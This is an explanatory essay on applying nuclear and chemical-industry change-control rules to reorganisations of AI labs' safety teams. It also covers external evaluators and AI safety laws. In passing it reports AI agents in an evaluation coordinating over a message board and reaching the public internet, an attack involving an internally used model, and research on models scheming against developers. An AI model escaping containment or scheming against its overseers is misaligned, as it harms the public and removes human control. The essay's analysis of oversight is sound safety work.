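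Companies that run hazardous industrial plants use a method called change control. Before reorganising, managers must assess how the change will affect safety, much as engineers assess a new valve before fitting it.

### Change control at British nuclear sites

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence. The last, Licence Condition 36, covers the organisation of the company that holds the licence. ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors updated in April 2026, gives the full text. The company must have enough money and staff to run the site safely. It must also control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, classify each change by its importance for safety, and document why the change is safe. ONR can order the company to halt a reorganisation, and the company then needs ONR's consent to restart it.

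A company can't tell what it will lose in a reorganisation unless it knows what it has. Each nuclear licence holder therefore keeps a "nuclear baseline", which ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* describes as the holder's way of showing that its structure, staffing and skills are good enough to manage nuclear safety. Inspectors also check that the people in the listed posts can realistically do the work.

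ONR warns inspectors about "salami slicing", in which a company makes a big change as a series of small ones that each look harmless. When OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in 2024, some of the team's projects went to the mission alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in early 2026. Each change was small, but a reviewer considering them together would have asked where the projects went after the second.

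Licence Condition 36 also covers changes to a company's board that could significantly affect nuclear safety. A similar rule at OpenAI in November 2023 would have required someone to assess the loss of three directors who had focused on AGI safety. Probably no one would have completed that assessment during the five-day crisis, but they could have done it soon afterwards.

ONR's *Hinkley Point B inspection ID 53806* (2026) covers a closed power station that is reorganising for dismantling. Inspectors found that people understood the baseline posts well and that managers were tracking the actions each change required. The site was also working to improve its training compliance, and ONR rated it green.

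### Guidance for chemical plants

In 1992 a fire at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford killed five employees during the cleaning of a vessel that held unstable sludge. A recent reorganisation had left inexperienced team leaders in charge of the cleaning and reporting to an overworked manager. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, cites the case in *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, its 2003 guidance for chemical plants and other sites where a major accident could happen. The guidance has less force than a licence condition, but employers who follow it meet their general legal duties.

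The nuclear and chemical guidance can be boiled down to five steps:

1. List every safety function that the change will affect, including informal jobs that nobody has written down.
2. Name the person who will hold each function afterwards.
3. Check that these people have the skills and the time, in an emergency as well as on a normal day.
4. Get an independent review of the plan.
5. Look again after the change, and start measuring beforehand so that there is something to compare.

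HSE recommends an independent review because managers in the middle of a reorganisation find it hard to be objective. They may be enthusiastic about their plan, short of money or exhausted. HSE also advises companies to finish the necessary training and other preparations before they cut or move staff.

### Splitting up a catastrophic-risk team

Suppose a lab has 12 people who assess catastrophic risks, and its managers want to divide them among the product and research teams. Everyone keeps their job. The first two steps might produce this table:

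| Safety function | Who holds it now | Who would hold it afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for help with biological weapons | Two biologists who check each other's work | One biologist in research and one in product | Nobody checks the results |
| Judging whether a model is safe to release | The team's leader | Three specialists, each for one risk | Nobody weighs the risks together |
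| Reading warnings from other staff | Whoever is watching the team's inbox | Nobody | Warnings go unread |
| Stopping a dangerous test at night | A team member on call | A product engineer on call | The engineer lacks training and authority |
| Remembering why each safety limit exists | The longest-serving member | The same person, now in product | Nobody else thinks to ask |

The third step would reveal a shortage of time. The 12 people work a total of 480 hours a week, and their safety functions take 400. If their new managers want 40% of their time for other work, 288 hours remain for safety. The shortfall of 112 hours is nearly three full-time jobs, although the lab has as many safety specialists as before. The shortfall would be worst just before a release, when the safety tests and the product work both need the most time.

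HSE also recommends that companies rehearse realistic emergencies on paper. The imaginary lab could rehearse the alert of 27 June 2026, after which OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue. A product engineer at the lab would now get that alert, and might understand it even less. The managers could also rehearse a restart. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, after repairs, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

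An independent reviewer might then suggest keeping a small central group to read the warnings and weigh the risks together. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020) notes that moving specialists away from a site limits local collaboration. Splitting up a central team could similarly limit collaboration among its specialists.

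After a shock, managers could track how long staff wait for a reply to a warning and how many tests are overdue. If the typical wait rises from one day to four, something has gone wrong, and the lab can act before there is an accident.

The lab could close most of the gaps in a few weeks by naming and training people, so none of this shows that it should keep the old team. Publishing such a table would also help outsiders. A published table might have settled much of the dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team.

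### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, had begun to receive access like that of employees. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

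METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

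Altman promised employee-like access too. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than he promised. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

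NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes further limits. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read the staff's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

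These limits would matter most after an organisational shock, because the first sign of trouble is often what staff tell each other, for example that nobody reads the warnings any more or that they are afraid to object. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish information from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

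Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because a model of this kind did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, and Transluce can complain directly to the committee. In 2023 the board depended on Altman for most of what it knew, so this gives the directors another source of information that doesn't pass through the chief executive.

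### Promises to government, and state laws

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Unless those standards also protect the safety teams once they exist, a company could form one in December and merge it into a product team in February without breaking its promise.

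State laws don't depend on a company's goodwill. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* also forbids retaliation, but the company can rewrite it. Legal protection is still limited, because a lab can give another reason for a dismissal, as OpenAI did in October 2026, and a court may take years to decide whether that reason was genuine.

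Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). At a hypothetical rate of 0.2 shocks per lab per year, there is about a 72% chance that at least one of six labs will have a shock before the audits begin. Even after they begin, an annual audit could miss a reorganisation for up to a year.

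### What happens when somebody leaves?

The table gives a best guess about how well each safeguard would work after the loss of one important person. It includes the rules OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face attack, such as the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm.

| Safeguard | The chief executive leaves | The head of safety leaves | The lab's contact person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
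| METR at Anthropic | A successor could end the access | METR would probably notice and could report it | Little effect, since METR's team works inside the company |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Current pilots probably continue, but later ones are in doubt | Findings may have nobody to act on them | Delay, though Transluce can go to the board committee |
| White House accord | A successor could drop a voluntary promise | The team remains but may lose influence | The auditor has to start again with someone new |
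| California's whistleblower protections | No change | Protection remains, but fewer people may understand a warning | Staff can still go to the authorities |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | No change | An auditor might notice, up to a year later | The lab still has to arrange an audit |
| OpenAI's rules on stopping a run | A successor could change them | The rules remain, but staff may apply them less well | Little effect if several people share on-call duty |

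A contact person matters more in a short project. If Transluce's contact at OpenAI left and OpenAI took two weeks to find another, a third of the pilot would pass without one. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, so a new chief executive could let the plan lapse.

As far as is publicly known, none of these arrangements requires a lab to assess a reorganisation before it happens, or to report one. A reorganisation might still come to light indirectly. OpenAI promises to update its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its processes change, so a new way of approving models should eventually appear there. But readers would learn of the change only after the company had made it, and nobody would have checked in advance whether it was safe.

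OpenAI's agreements with state attorneys general may offer some protection. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning to protect OpenAI's non-profit mission, argues that the agreements left the non-profit in full control of certain safety decisions, such as how soon to resume training after an incident. A new chief executive couldn't take that power away just by reorganising the company. The group also sees early signs that the non-profit isn't using its power as firmly as it should.

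### Would change control get in the way of reform?

A lab that has to assess every reorganisation may put off useful ones. In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work soon after discovering the Hugging Face attack. Six weeks of paperwork before the move would have left its systems exposed for longer. AI labs also reorganise far more often than power stations do, so they would have more assessments to do.

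The nuclear rules partly address this by requiring more review for more dangerous changes, so a minor change needs only a quick check. A lab could go further and let managers add safety staff immediately and complete the review later, but require a full review before they remove safety staff or reduce their authority. But managers can describe almost any change as an improvement. OpenAI said that merging its safety and research teams would involve safety staff earlier, and it may have been right. Someone independent would have to decide which changes could go ahead before a full review.

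Change control also can't stop people from resigning. If half of a safety team leaves, there is no proposal to review. The nuclear baseline is more useful than the review process in that case, because the company can use it to see what it has lost. ONR's inspectors also ask whether a board is willing to delay its programme if the organisation can no longer run it safely. An AI lab could decide in advance to pause its most dangerous tests whenever fewer than, say, four qualified people are available to monitor them. Competition makes such a promise hard to keep, and Anthropic has already dropped one promise to pause.

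### Rules that nobody understands

Written rules can outlast the knowledge needed to apply them. A new employee may follow a checklist and still miss a danger that an experienced one would have noticed. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, depends on someone being able to tell whether an alarm is false. In June, the on-call staff found the agents' message board and still thought the evaluation could continue, so a deadline alone might not have changed their decision.

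ONR tries to prevent this by having inspectors talk to ordinary workers as well as directors. A lab could do something similar by presenting new staff with a past incident and seeing whether they would stop the test. But there is no agreed list of the skills an AI lab needs, whereas nuclear engineers have decades of experience of what a plant needs. Any baseline a lab wrote today would probably omit something important, and the lab would have to revise it with almost every new generation of models.

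### Access that a lab can take away

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees.

The criticism that METR lacks authority is hard to dispute. METR can publish a warning, but it can't halt a reorganisation, as ONR can, or keep a lab closed, as the regulator did with the Millstone reactors. The criticism that it lacks independence is weaker, because METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic. An evaluator without formal power can still be useful if a lab's directors, customers or lawmakers act on what it publishes.

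Evaluators inside a lab may also see things that a test of a finished model can't reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. A reorganisation changes those procedures and norms, so labs could agree to tell their evaluators about any planned change to a safety team and let them publish an opinion on it.

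Labs could also make evaluators' access harder to withdraw by signing longer contracts that require a notice period and a public explanation if either side ends them. A new chief executive could still end that access, but the decision would be public.
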